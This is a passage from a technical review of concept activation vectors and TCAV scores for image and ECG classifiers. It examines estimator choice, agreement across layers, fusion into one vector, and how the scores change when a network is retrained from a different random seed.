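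The spatial norm, which is the length of v(p) at each position, shows which positions a CAV covers. For ordinary striped pictures in a late layer of ResNet-50, the norms were even across the grid when averaged over many CAVs, but each individual CAV had its own uneven pattern, which changed with the negative set. A single CAV can therefore favour one part of the picture even when the positive examples do not.

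Redrawing the negative examples does not remove a bias in the positive ones. In the skin images, the norms for every clinical feature were highest in the centre, because the collection centres each lesion. The norms for dark borders were highest at the top. Nicolson and colleagues retrained the confounder CAVs on randomly flipped images. This raised the CAVs' accuracy and gave significant scores in more layers. The pattern for dark borders changed only slightly, which suggests the network itself represents borders unevenly.

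### Pooled and species-balanced birds

In the bird experiment in *α-TCAV*, the target changes while the images stay the same. Schnoor and colleagues kept a ResNet-18 fixed, trained a small nonlinear classifier on top of it three times, and tested ten attributes against ten bird classes. They computed 250 difference-of-means CAVs at each sample size (40, 160 and 400) and compared the resulting scores with two reference directions estimated from separate images.

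The pooled reference is the mean of all images with the attribute minus the mean of all images without it. The species-balanced reference takes that difference within each species and then averages over species with equal weight. The two differ because attributes are more common in some species than in others. Let p₊(s) and p₋(s) be the shares of species s among the positives and negatives, and μ₊(s) and μ₋(s) its average activations with and without the attribute. Then

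m₊ − m₋ = Σ p₊(s) [μ₊(s) − μ₋(s)] + Σ [p₊(s) − p₋(s)] μ₋(s)

The sum with μ₊(s) − μ₋(s) measures the attribute within species. The other sum depends only on the difference in species mix between the two groups, so it is zero when both have the same mix.

Suppose species A has the attribute in 90% of its photographs and species B in 10%, with equal numbers of photographs. One activation is 5 higher for species A than for species B, and another is 1 higher when the attribute is present. The pooled direction is (4, 1) and the balanced direction is (0, 1). For a class whose output has gradient (−1, 2), the pooled sensitivity is −2 and the balanced sensitivity is +2, and adding more photographs sampled the same way would not change either value.

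In the real data, the share of images with positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two references. The scoring method affected the ranking of concepts much less, with rank correlations close to one between each smooth score and its sign-count counterpart.

As the number of images N grew, the variance of every score fell, but for some smooth methods the error against the balanced reference rose modestly. Noise pulls those scores towards 0.5, and reducing it moves them towards the pooled value. For example, if the balanced value is 0.4 and the pooled value is 0.9, a noisy score might average 0.6 with 40 images and 0.85 with 400, so its squared bias would grow from 0.04 to 0.20.

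Which reference is correct depends on the purpose. The pooled direction describes how images with the attribute differ from the rest of the collection, including differences in species. The balanced direction is closer to what people usually mean by the attribute, but it requires species photographed both with and without the attribute. Schnoor and colleagues caution that agreement with a reference CAV does not show what would happen if someone changed the attribute in a bird.

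### Classifier and difference-of-means directions against a known answer

Pahde and colleagues added the concepts to the images themselves, so they had each image with and without the concept. They wrote timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion collection, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and swapped body parts on synthetic birds. For each image, subtracting the activations without the concept from those with it gives the true direction. They measured the average cosine between the CAV and these true directions, and they measured separability as the AUC from ranking images by their position along the CAV.

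On all three collections and in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the difference of means had a higher cosine with the true direction than the support vector machine, but the support vector machine had higher separability. The same pattern held for ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. Rescaling the activations beforehand helped the classifiers, but the difference of means remained closer to the true direction.

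A two-dimensional case based on their noise proof shows how a vector can be better at one task and worse at the other. Let the concept add 1 to the first activation, so the true direction is (1, 0). Both activations also contain independent noise with variance 0.1 and shared noise with variance 0.5. With many examples, the two estimators give these results:

| Estimator | Direction | Cosine with true direction | Separability (AUC) |
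|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Best linear classifier | (1, −0.83) | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Subtracting most of the second activation cancels the shared noise, which makes the concept easier to detect but turns the vector 40 degrees away from the concept's direction. High CAV accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the vector points in the correct direction.

The units of the activations can also affect how well a concept vector matches the true direction. Multiplying one activation by γ multiplies the corresponding entry of both the true direction and the difference of means by γ, but it divides the corresponding weight of an unpenalised logistic regression by γ. If the classifier's weights were exactly aligned with a true direction of (1, 1), multiplying one activation by 10 would reduce the cosine between them from 1 to 0.20.

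Pahde and colleagues also tested the directions by using them to repair networks. They fine-tuned each network with a penalty on its sensitivity along the CAV, which should remove its reliance on the timestamp if the CAV's direction is correct. On test images that all carried timestamps, the repair raised VGG16's accuracy from 28% to 36% with the support vector machine's direction and to 69% with the difference of means, while accuracy on clean images fell by one or two points. This is stronger evidence than the cosines because it depends on how the network behaves. For ResNet-18 and the brightened X-rays, however, logistic regression did better, reaching 74% compared with 67% for the difference of means. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other relevant signals were correlated with the brightness.

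Correlation of that kind confounds a difference of means. Their proof that noise averages out assumes that the noise is independent of the concept label. If some other feature is more common among the positive examples, the vector also contains the difference in that feature between the two groups, at any sample size. This happens with the species mix in the bird photographs. It could also happen with the timestamps, which appear only on melanomas, so contrasting timestamped images with lesions of every type would give a direction for "timestamp and melanoma".

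A classifier can be the better choice under such confounding. In the example with species A and B, if we add independent noise with variance 1 to both activations, Fisher's discriminant gives less weight to the species activation because it varies widely within both groups. The resulting direction, (1.23, 1), has a cosine of 0.63 with the balanced direction, compared with 0.24 for the difference of means. So the results of Pahde and colleagues support using the difference of means when the two groups differ only in the concept, which the analyst has to ensure by choosing suitable negatives. For the timestamps, these are melanomas without timestamps.

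## Measurements at different layers of the same network

An analyst has to pick a layer even when the example images are well chosen. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks of layers, and each block gives its own CAV for "striped" and its own TCAV score. If the scores disagree, more runs or a better estimator may reduce the disagreement, unless the "striped" CAV represents something different at each depth.

### When vectors in two layers have the same effect

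A cosine can't compare CAVs from two layers, because their entries refer to different activations and usually differ in number. Nicolson and colleagues compare their effects instead. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations a of an earlier layer into those of a later layer. Let u be the earlier layer's CAV and v the later layer's. The two are layer-consistent if, for every input,

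f(a + u) = f(a) + v

Moving along u in the earlier layer then changes the class outputs by the same amount as moving along v in the later layer.

This condition restricts f severely. Take a matrix M for which Mu = v, such as M = vuᵀ/‖u‖², and let r(a) = f(a) − Ma be whatever remains of f. Then

r(a + u) − r(a) = [f(a + u) − f(a)] − Mu = v − v = 0

So r repeats every time the activations move by u, and f is the sum of a linear part and a part that is periodic along the CAV. Conversely, any f of this form with Mu = v satisfies the definition. Nicolson and colleagues reach the same result by differentiating the condition. They add that the linear part can't be zero, because v would then be zero too.

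For example, f(a) = 2a + sin(2πa) meets the condition for u = 1, since a step of 1 always raises f by 2. It fails for u = 0.5, where the change ranges from −1 to 3 depending on the starting point.

TCAV uses infinitely small steps, and for these a periodic r no longer allows f to be nonlinear along u. If the condition has to hold for steps of every size along u, r must be constant in that direction and f must be exactly linear. f may still curve in other directions. For example, f(a₁, a₂) = a₁ + a₂³ has the consistent vectors u = (1, 0) and v = 1.

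Trained networks are unlikely to meet even this weaker requirement. Most convolutional networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to a ReLU's input raises its output by 1 if the input was 2, by 0.5 if it was −0.5, and not at all if it was −3. A consistent vector would exist only if every unit that u affects stayed on the same side of zero for all images, but a network is nonlinear because some units switch on for some images and off for others. Adding 1 to the input of the S-shaped sigmoid function raises its output by 0.231 if the input was 0 and by 0.029 if it was 3, and no nonzero step changes the output by the same amount from every starting point. A network could learn a periodic function, but its period would have to match the CAV in both direction and length.

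The theorem rules out only exact equality, so it doesn't establish how large the mismatch is in practice or how much it affects the score.

### Measuring the mismatch

Nicolson and colleagues define the consistency error as the length of the difference between the two sides of the condition:

ε = ‖f(a + u) − (f(a) + v)‖

They scaled both vectors to 1% of the average activation length in their layer, to keep the altered activations realistic. They then held u fixed as an ordinary CAV and tried several choices of v. The table gives the results for the concept "striped" in a layer near the end of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

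| Vector in the later layer | Purpose | Consistency error |
|---|---|---|
| Vector optimised by gradient descent to minimise the error | Lower benchmark | Lowest, but above zero |
| Ordinary "striped" CAV | The case of interest | Above the optimised vector, below the random ones |
| Earlier CAV passed through the network, f(u) | Tests whether f preserves vector addition | Above zero |
| CAV from random images, or a random direction | Upper benchmark | Above the ordinary CAV |

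A short calculation shows what the benchmarks separate. Let d(x) = f(a(x) + u) − f(a(x)) be the change that u causes in the later layer for image x, and let d̄ be its average over images. For any v,

average of ‖d(x) − v‖² = average of ‖d(x) − d̄‖² + ‖d̄ − v‖²

The term with d(x) − d̄ measures how much the change varies from image to image. No choice of v can reduce it, and it is zero only if u has the same effect on every image. The term ‖d̄ − v‖² measures how far v is from the average change. Optimising v removes almost all of this term (Nicolson and colleagues minimise the length rather than its square, which gives a slightly different centre). The optimised vector's remaining error therefore comes from the network's nonlinearity. The ordinary CAV has extra error because of how analysts compute CAVs. Changing the length of v lowered the minimum error only slightly, so most of the mismatch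 is in the direction of v.

The result for f(u) is weaker evidence. If f were linear apart from a constant offset, so that f(a) = Ma + b, consistent vectors would exist, but f(u) = Mu + b would still differ from the correct vector, Mu, by b.

### Contradictory scores

The chain rule connects the mismatch to the score. Let h be the part of the network above the later layer, and J(a) the matrix of derivatives of f at a. The concept sensitivities of one image in the two layers are

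S_early = ∇h(f(a)) · J(a)u

S_late = ∇h(f(a)) · v

and their difference is ∇h(f(a)) · (J(a)u − v). Only the part of the mismatch that lies along the gradient reaches the score, so a large consistency error can leave the score unchanged. A small one can reverse the vote of an image whose sensitivity is near zero.

Both sensitivities describe the same final output, and S_early is the later layer's sensitivity to the vector J(a)u. If "striped" scores 0.9 in one layer and 0.1 in the next, the scores differ because they belong to directions with different effects, not because the network reversed its use of stripes between the two layers.

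Nicolson and colleagues found such contradictions between adjacent layers. In a small convolutional network trained on the synthetic Elements images, they tested the concept "cross" for the class "solid red squares". The concept's measured influence was positive in the fourth convolutional layer and negative in the fifth. A negative influence is easier to explain, because each image contains only four shapes and a cross takes the place of a possible square. CAV accuracy was above 93% in every layer tested, so it gave no reason to prefer one layer's result.

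In the ResNet-50, "striped" had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in the second-to-last block, whereas earlier layers showed no sensitivity to it. Accuracy was above 96% throughout. An analyst who tested only an earlier layer would conclude that stripes don't matter for tigers. The late result could mislead too, because leopards have spots, so the "striped" direction there may include patterned fur in general.

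### How often the scores disagree

To count such cases, Nicolson and colleagues introduced the layer consistency score. If q is the share of layers whose TCAV score lies above the null score, then

layer consistency = |2(q − 0.5)|

Layer consistency is 1 when all layers fall on the same side of the null and 0 when they split evenly. If four of five layers are above the null and one is below, q is 0.8 and layer consistency is 0.6.

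That value is less impressive than it sounds, because chance alone produces fairly large values. If each of five layers fell above or below the null by an independent coin flip, the layer consistency would be 1 with probability 2/32, 0.6 with probability 10/32 and 0.2 with probability 20/32. The average would be 0.375 with five layers but 0.273 with eight, so values from networks with different numbers of layers are not directly comparable.

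| | Elements network | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Class–concept pairs | 690 | 96 |
| Mean layer consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Average share of layers on the majority side | 92% | 93% |
| Pairs at or below 0.5 | 23% | 14% |
| Pairs at exactly 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

The majority share follows from the mean because a majority share of m gives a layer consistency of 2m − 1. The ImageNet figures cover 16 concepts and six classes over the last eight blocks that Nicolson and colleagues considered suitable for testing.

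Most pairs of layers agree far more than they would by chance. Beating chance is easy, however, because neighbouring layers process the same images and share most of their information, and any bias in the positive examples affects all the layers in the same way.

The measure also misses some kinds of disagreement. If the null is 0.5, scores of 0.55 and 0.99 count as agreeing, while scores of 0.49 and 0.51 count as contradictory. Nicolson and colleagues describe it as a measure of agreement among significant scores, so a concept that is significant in only one layer would get a perfect 1. The late "striped" result for tigers, one of their main examples of layer dependence, could therefore count as full agreement.

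### Why the last layer gives only 0 or 1

In many convolutional networks, only average pooling and a linear output follow the last convolutional layer. Suppose that this layer has P positions, with a list of activations a(p) at each. Pooling averages the lists, and the class output is a weighted sum of the averages:

h = w · (1/P) Σ a(p) + b

The gradient with respect to a(p) is w/P at every position, whatever the image. The concept sensitivity is therefore

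S(x) = (1/P) Σ w · v(p) = w · v̄

where v̄ is the CAV averaged over positions. Since x doesn't appear on the right, every image has the same sensitivity. Either all the images vote "positive" or none do, and the TCAV score of a single run is exactly 1 or 0.

*E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any layer followed only by a linear map and a constant offset, and names ResNet, Inception and DenseNet as networks with such a layer. The effect also appears in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026), where every run at the last layers of ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 scored 0 or 1.

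Averaging over runs again produces values between 0 and 1, but an average of 0.8 over 30 runs means that 24 sets of negative examples gave a positive w · v̄ and six did not. It doesn't measure the share of zebra images for which sensitivity to stripes is positive, because that share is all or none in each run. The standard deviation between those runs is 0.4, even though all images give the same result within each run.

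The derivation applies to the raw class output. Many networks convert these outputs into probabilities with a softmax, which makes each class's probability depend on all the other outputs. If an analyst differentiates the probability instead, the gradient changes from image to image and scores between 0 and 1 become possible. With only two classes, the softmax just multiplies the gradient by a positive number, so the score is still 0 or 1.

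One of the contradictions that Nicolson and colleagues report involves such a layer. In their melanoma network, the concept "ruler" scored above the null in a block of the third stage and below it in the final block. The CAV accuracies at the two layers differed by less than one percentage point. Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion about the ruler concept. Because the final-block score is an average of zeros and ones, the two scores would be hard to compare even if both had fallen on the same side of the null.

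### Disagreement that comes from the estimator

Classifier CAVs can contradict each other across layers even if the network between the layers is linear. Suppose the only operation between two layers multiplies the second activation by 10. An unpenalised classifier's weight for that activation shrinks by the same factor, so a CAV of (1, 1) in the earlier layer becomes (1, 0.1) in the later one. The later-layer vector consistent with (1, 1) is instead (1, 10). If the class output has gradient (1, −0.5) in the later layer, its gradient in the earlier layer is (1, −5), and the sensitivities are as follows.

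| Estimator | Earlier CAV | Earlier sensitivity | Later CAV | Later sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | (1, 1) | −4 | (1, 0.1) | 0.95 |
| Difference of means | (1, 1) | −4 | (1, 10) | −4 |

The classifier's answer changes sign even though the network has only rescaled one activation. The difference of means avoids this when f(a) = Ma + b, because the difference between the group means in the later layer is then M(m₊ − m₋), which is exactly the consistent vector. This match is not guaranteed when f is nonlinear.

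The measurements by Aslam and colleagues support the same conclusion. They computed 30 CAVs per concept using the difference of means, which they call SignalCAV, on four architectures and five datasets of images and text. Compared with support vector machines, this method produced TCAV scores that varied less between runs and were more consistent in the last block of the network. They conclude that the choice of estimator explains much of the variability reported in earlier work.

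They measure agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average absolute difference in TCAV score over all concepts. Agreement with the penultimate layer, just before the linear output, declined gradually with distance but was mostly above 0.75 up to four layers back. They therefore recommend computing scores only at the penultimate layer when the layer of interest is among the last five. This takes much less computation because a single product w · v replaces a gradient for every image.

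With an agreement of 0.75, that substitution is reasonable for quickly screening many concepts, but not for deciding whether a network relies on a particular one. For example, four concepts that score 1, 1, 0 and 0 in the penultimate layer and 1, 1, 0 and 1 in an earlier layer have an agreement of 0.75, even though the fourth concept has opposite scores in the two layers. A difference of 0.25 in every score would give the same agreement.

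### Stability at different depths

The scores could also disagree because CAVs are harder to estimate in some layers than in others. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, examined this in three object detectors and three image classifiers. They defined stability as the product of two quantities:

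- Separability is the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy that balances missed examples against false alarms) when the CAV separates one concept from the other concepts.
- Consistency is the average cosine between CAVs from 15 repeated fits in the same layer. Unlike layer consistency, it involves no comparison between layers.

The concepts were heads, legs and torsos for the detectors, and stripes, zigzags and dots for the classifiers. Each CAV used 80 training images. The table shows stability for ordinary CAVs, which keep every activation in the layer.

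| Network | First layer tested | Most stable layer | Last layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (detector) | 0.20 | 0.63 (8th of 10) | 0.51 |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 0.15 | 0.65 (10th of 10) | 0.65 |
| SSD (detector) | 0.14 | 0.71 (10th of 10) | 0.71 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.52 | 0.69 (4th of 7) | 0.63 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.48 | 0.75 (6th of 7) | 0.73 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.29 | 0.82 (6th of 7) | 0.63 |

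In all six networks, stability was lowest in the first layer tested. The layer where it was highest ranged from the middle of the network to its end, and was the last layer in only two networks.

The product does not show which of its factors changed. In YOLOv5, both factors improved with depth, and the average cosine rose from 0.35 to 0.60. In ResNet-50, the cosine fell from 0.73 in the first layer to 0.65 in the last, so the deeper CAVs were no more repeatable. They scored better only because the concepts became easier to separate.

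Averaging the activations over all positions before fitting the CAV raised each network's best stability to about 0.9. In the first YOLOv5 layer, it raised stability from 0.20 to 0.73. The resulting CAV is shorter, so it has fewer weights to estimate, but it can no longer represent where in the picture a concept appears.

Mikriukov and colleagues also checked whether unstable gradients affect the sign of the concept sensitivity. They compared the ordinary gradient with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of 50 slightly noisy copies of an image. For ordinary CAVs in ResNet-50, smoothing changed the sign in 146 of 1,500 cases (10%) in the first layer and in no cases in the last. They attribute the difference between layers to gradients becoming less stable as they pass back through more layers.

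The last-layer result probably has another cause as well. The 1,500 cases were 500 images with three concepts each, and exactly 500 had a positive sign and 1,000 a negative one. This would happen if every image had a positive sign for the same concept and a negative sign for the other two. A ReLU still follows the tested convolution, so the 0-or-1 result doesn't strictly apply, but the gradients there may have varied too little between images to change any sign. The absence of sign changes would then come from the network's output stage, and it doesn't make the last layer's CAV more trustworthy.

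### Fusing the layers into one vector

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, propose to remove the dependence on the layer by building a single "global" CAV. The method has three training stages:

1. An autoencoder for each layer compresses that layer's CAVs to a common length, usually 4,096 numbers, and learns to reconstruct the originals from them.
2. A contrastive loss aligns the compressed vectors. It pulls together the vectors for the same concept from different layers and pushes them away from vectors trained on random images only.
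3. An attention module, which learns how much weight to give each layer, combines the aligned vectors into one.

Each layer's decoder then turns the global vector back into a CAV for that layer, and the analyst computes a TCAV score with it in the usual way.

He and colleagues tested nine class–concept pairs on three networks, using 50 images per concept and ten random sets of 50. The standard deviation of the scores across layers fell in all 27 cases. The following figures average their results over the nine pairs.

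| Network | Ordinary TCAV | With the global vector |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.168 | 0.053 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.096 | 0.045 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.108 | 0.034 |

For "dotted" and the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation dropped from 0.218 to 0.019. He et al. also report a "range ratio", but several of its values exceed 1, which their formula doesn't allow for scores between 0 and 1. They report that the fused scores rose less than ordinary ones when they altered the concept images to attack one layer.

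The fall in variation is much less impressive than it looks, because the fusion module trains on it directly. Its loss is

3 × (variance of the TCAV scores across layers) + 1 × (1 − cosine with each layer's own CAV)

with the cosine term averaged over layers. A method that minimises the variance between layers will naturally report a low variance between layers. He and colleagues varied the weights for "striped" and "zebra" in GoogLeNet, and their results show how much depends on this choice.

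| Weight on variance : weight on similarity to the original CAVs | Mean score | Standard deviation across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV, no fusion | 0.783 | 0.185 |
| 1 : 3 | 0.820 | 0.192 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.841 | 0.172 |
| 3 : 1 (default) | 0.699 | 0.042 |

With equal weights, the global vector was hardly more consistent than ordinary TCAV. The large improvement appeared only when the variance had three times the weight, and the mean score then fell by 0.14. When He and colleagues removed the similarity terms, the scores were about 0.5 in every layer, which is almost perfectly consistent but gives no information about the concept.

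The loss also makes the vector depend on TCAV scores for a particular class. An ordinary CAV for "striped" comes only from striped and comparison images. After the fusion stage, the "striped" direction also depends partly on the scores it produces for zebra images, so the result is less independent as evidence of how the network treats zebras.

### Noise or different aspects of a concept

Fusion makes sense if the layers provide noisy measurements of one quantity. But Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the layers represent different components of the same concept, in which case their scores measure different things. To visualise this, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the activations pointed strongly along a CAV. For "car" in ResNet-50, the images from earlier layers showed box-like shapes but nothing recognisable as a car, while those from later layers showed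 whole sections of cars. The evidence is only visual, but it fits the usual finding that later layers respond to more complex features.

GoogLeNet's scores for "ladybug" show a similar shift. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that "polka dotted" mattered most in earlier layers, while later layers also used "striped". They suspect that the stripes are blades of grass, which appear in many ladybug photographs. Their mean-based CAVs and support vector machines both showed that dots were important in early layers, so the choice of estimator probably does not explain that result. Averaging the scores over layers would hide the possible reliance on grass, which an analyst would want to find.

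Sampling error doesn't easily account for the variation between layers either. Even if single runs had a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of ten independent runs would have one of about 0.06, well below the typical spread of 0.168 across GoogLeNet's layers. If each layer's score is such an average, most of that spread must come from something other than the random choice of negatives. The rescaling example and the results of Aslam and colleagues suggest that classifier CAVs may contribute a good part of it. Switching to the difference of means would reduce that part, but the layers could still disagree.

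He and colleagues rightly say that some layer-specific scores are misleading. In one late GoogLeNet layer, every concept they tested scored high for "zebra", including "dotted". But a comparison with random CAVs can identify such a layer without any fusion, and Kim and colleagues' significance test rejected a high score for "dotted" in the same network. If two layers score 0.9 and two score 0.1, a fused score near 0.5 would suggest that the concept has no influence, even though each pair of scores may reflect a real effect of a different visual feature. Reporting the score and its standard deviation for each layer lets readers see this disagreement.

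An analyst can investigate a contradiction further by mapping the earlier CAV, u, into the later layer, where it becomes the direction J(a)u for each image. If this direction is close to the later CAV and the sensitivities are near zero, small errors in the vectors can explain the contradiction. If it is still far from the later CAV after the analyst averages over many runs and uses a difference-of-means CAV, the two layers probably capture different features under the same label.

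Agreement between layers does not prove that an explanation is correct. In the melanoma network, many clinical features had similar scores across layers, but Nicolson and colleagues rejected those scores because they distrusted the CAVs.

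## Retraining the same network from a different random start

Retraining a network with the same architecture and data might change its score for stripes, even if every layer of the original network gave the same score. Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, so two runs end with different weights even when they are equally accurate. The claim "ResNet-50 uses stripes to recognise zebras" covers all such runs, but an analyst usually measures only one.

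### The same function in different coordinates

The cosine between two runs' CAVs can't test that claim. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, point out that the units of a hidden layer have no fixed order. Moving a unit to another position, along with its incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's outputs.

In the four-zebra example, the layer had two units, the difference-of-means CAV was (2, −1) and the TCAV score was 0.75. Swapping the two units changes the mean of the striped examples to (3, 4), the mean of the random examples to (4, 2) and the CAV to (−1, 2). Zebra A's gradient changes from (2, 1) to (1, 2), so its sensitivity is −1 + 4 = 3, as before. The other three sensitivities and the TCAV score also stay the same, but the cosine between the old and new CAVs is −0.80. In a layer of any size, a CAV whose entries average zero has an average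 cosine of zero with randomly reordered copies of itself.

Training runs differ in more than the order of their units. Suppose the activations b of one run are an invertible linear function of the activations a of another,

b = Ma + c

and the two networks give the same output for every picture, so that h₂(Ma + c) = h₁(a). By the chain rule, their gradients satisfy g₂ = M⁻ᵀg₁, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M transposed. The constant c cancels from a difference of means, which leaves v₂ = Mv₁. The sensitivity in the second network is therefore

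g₂ · v₂ = g₁ᵀM⁻¹Mv₁ = g₁ · v₁

Every picture keeps its sensitivity, whatever M is.

Classifier CAVs behave differently. An unpenalised logistic regression that draws the same boundary in both networks must have w₂ · b equal to w₁ · a plus a constant, which requires w₂ = M⁻ᵀw₁. The sensitivity becomes

g₂ · w₂ = g₁ᵀ(MᵀM)⁻¹w₁

This equals g₁ · w₁ for all gradients and weights only if MᵀM is the identity matrix, which means that M preserves lengths and angles, as rotations, reflections and permutations do. These also leave a penalty on ‖w‖² unchanged, so the result holds for support vector machines and penalised logistic regression too. Under other changes of coordinates, a classifier's sensitivities generally change, and some may change sign.

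Such changes can occur in ordinary networks. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activation ten times as large without changing the network's outputs. In an earlier example, the same rescaling reversed a classifier's sensitivity between two layers, and it can do the same between two runs. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different TCAV scores if the concept vector comes from a classifier, but not if it comes from the difference of means.

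Real runs are related only approximately. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) starts from the finding that two runs often give similar dot products between the activations of any two pictures. When that holds, some length-preserving matrix A nearly maps one run's activations onto the other's, and a standard formula gives the A with the smallest average squared error. In two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the main weight directions of the first layer line up without A because both networks receive the same pixels, but those of the second layer line up only after applying A. To compare two CAVs directly, an analyst should therefore take the cosine between Av₁ and v₂, though comparing the scores requires no alignment.

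### Five networks trained to detect atrial fibrillation

Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, made this comparison on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They used AFNet, a small convolutional network that detects atrial fibrillation (AF), a disorder in which the heart beats irregularly. The data were 84 recordings of about a day each, cut into 10-second windows. The network's AUC was 0.976 on patients who were not in the training data.

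They tested three concepts defined from the dataset's annotations: irregular timing between beats, the proportion of abnormal ("ectopic") beats, and the distance in time to a change of rhythm. They measured each concept after the second, third and fourth of the network's four blocks, giving nine combinations of concept and depth. For each combination, they fitted 200 logistic-regression CAVs, each to a fresh sample of up to 300 positive and 300 comparison windows. They also fitted 200 null CAVs to randomly labelled windows. They compared the two sets of scores with a permutation test, correcting for the nine combinations tested.

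AF windows contain more irregular beats than other windows, so a CAV for irregularity might simply separate AF from non-AF. To check this, Jennah and colleagues rebuilt all the CAVs from non-AF windows only. Six of the nine results kept their direction and significance. Of the others, one reversed, one lost significance and one gained it.

They then trained four more copies of the network, each with a new seed that changed the starting weights and the order of the training data but not which patients were used for training and testing. They repeated the controlled analysis on each copy. In the table, a plus sign means the concept raised the AF output more often than null CAVs did, a minus sign means it did so less often, and brackets mark nonsignificant results.

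| Concept | Depth | Original network | Four retrained networks | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | + | +, +, +, + | Replicates |
| Irregular timing | Middle | − | −, +, +, (+) | Reversal |
| Irregular timing | Final | + | (−), +, (−), + | Inconclusive |
| Ectopic beats | Early | + | +, +, +, + | Replicates |
| Ectopic beats | Middle | − | −, +, +, + | Reversal |
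| Ectopic beats | Final | + | (−), +, +, + | Inconclusive |
| Distance to rhythm change | Early | + | −, −, −, + | Reversal |
| Distance to rhythm change | Middle | (−) | −, −, −, − | Replicates |
| Distance to rhythm change | Final | − | (+), −, +, + | Reversal |

Jennah and colleagues report that three combinations replicated, two were inconclusive and four showed unstable direction. However, they count a combination as replicated only if all five networks give a significant result in the same direction, and the original network's result for distance to rhythm change at the middle depth was not significant. By that rule, two combinations replicated and three were inconclusive. Reclassifying this combination makes little practical difference, because its results were in the same direction in all five networks.

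Comparing the study's two tables of results strengthens the finding. The six results that the confound control left unchanged are the two that clearly replicated and the four that reversed. So two thirds of the results that had passed both a significance test and a confound check reversed direction after retraining. This could not have been detected by comparing the 200 CAVs for each network, because they all came from the same trained weights.

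A reversal needed only one significant disagreement with the original network, whereas replication needed all five networks to agree. This makes reversals easier to find, but all four reversals still count if the rule requires two such disagreements. Comparing every pair of networks removes the dependence on which one came first. In 20 of the 90 possible comparisons (22%), both networks gave significant results with opposite signs.

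### How far the electrocardiogram result reaches

The study covers one architecture, one dataset and one signal-classification task, and it appeared in a minor journal. Jennah and colleagues present the four reversals as a warning, not an estimate of how often reversals occur. Even the unanimous results are quite uncertain. If 45% of all possible training runs gave a different result, a sample of five would still include none of them about one time in 20.

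The labels also don't show how large each effect is. With 200 CAVs on each side, even a small difference from the null score can be statistically significant, so a "reversal" could be a change from 0.57 to 0.43, both scores that most readers would consider close to neutral.

The choice of estimator is a more serious problem. Jennah and colleagues used logistic regression, so differences in coordinates may have caused some of the reversals. The original network's result for irregular timing at the middle depth gives some reason to suspect the estimator. Irregular timing is a defining feature of AF, yet the score was negative both with and without the confound control. A classifier that tilts its boundary away from noisy directions could produce a negative score, but so could a nonlinear network. Repeating the analysis with difference-of-means CAVs would help separate the two explanations without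 further training.

At the final depth, only average pooling and the classification head come after the CAV's layer. If that head is a single linear layer, each CAV again gives a score of exactly 0 or 1, so the results at that depth don't reflect differences between patients' windows.

### Evidence from image classifiers

No published study seems to have trained an image classifier from several random starts and compared the TCAV scores across runs. There also seem to be no such comparisons between CAVs and concept embedding models, which learn a vector for each labelled concept during training.

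Many papers on CAVs report repeated runs, but they repeat a step other than training the full network. Mikriukov and colleagues refit the CAV, and Nicolson and colleagues changed the example images. Schnoor and colleagues varied "network seeds", but they refit only the output head on fixed features. None of these procedures retrains the layer in which the concept lies.

Retraining studies with other kinds of explanation suggest that retraining can affect image classifiers too. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their random choices. The "Rashomon effect" is the existence of many equally good models for one task. When all the random choices varied, their ResNet-20 networks for CIFAR-10 had a mean accuracy of 86.7%, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage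 points. Yet on up to about half of the test images, at least two of the near-best networks predicted different classes.

That figure grows with the number of networks in the pool, so it overstates how much two typical runs differ. Two networks that are each 87% accurate can disagree on at most 26% of the images. Apicella and colleagues also found that even when two networks predicted the same class for an image, the most influential pixels differed. On tabular data, the starting weights caused more disagreement than the order of the data or randomly switching off units during training. On images, the three had more similar effects. The ECG study varied the starting weights and the data order together, so it can't show which mattered.

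Changing the random seed can also change a vision transformer's explanations. In one configuration in *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), two of three seeds gave the pattern of patch-level explanation that the settings usually favour, and the third gave the inverse pattern.

These studies show that equally accurate networks don't necessarily have the same explanations. They measure pixels and patches, though, so they don't show how much a TCAV score would change.

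### Whether two runs learn the same concepts

A score could change after retraining because the second network never learned the concept. Researchers have studied how much two training runs have in common since at least 2015. That year, Li and colleagues trained four copies of a network similar to AlexNet, an early image classifier, on ImageNet, with accuracies ranging only from 58.65% to 58.84%. For each unit in one network, Li and colleagues looked for the unit in another whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

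| Convolutional layer | Units without a match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

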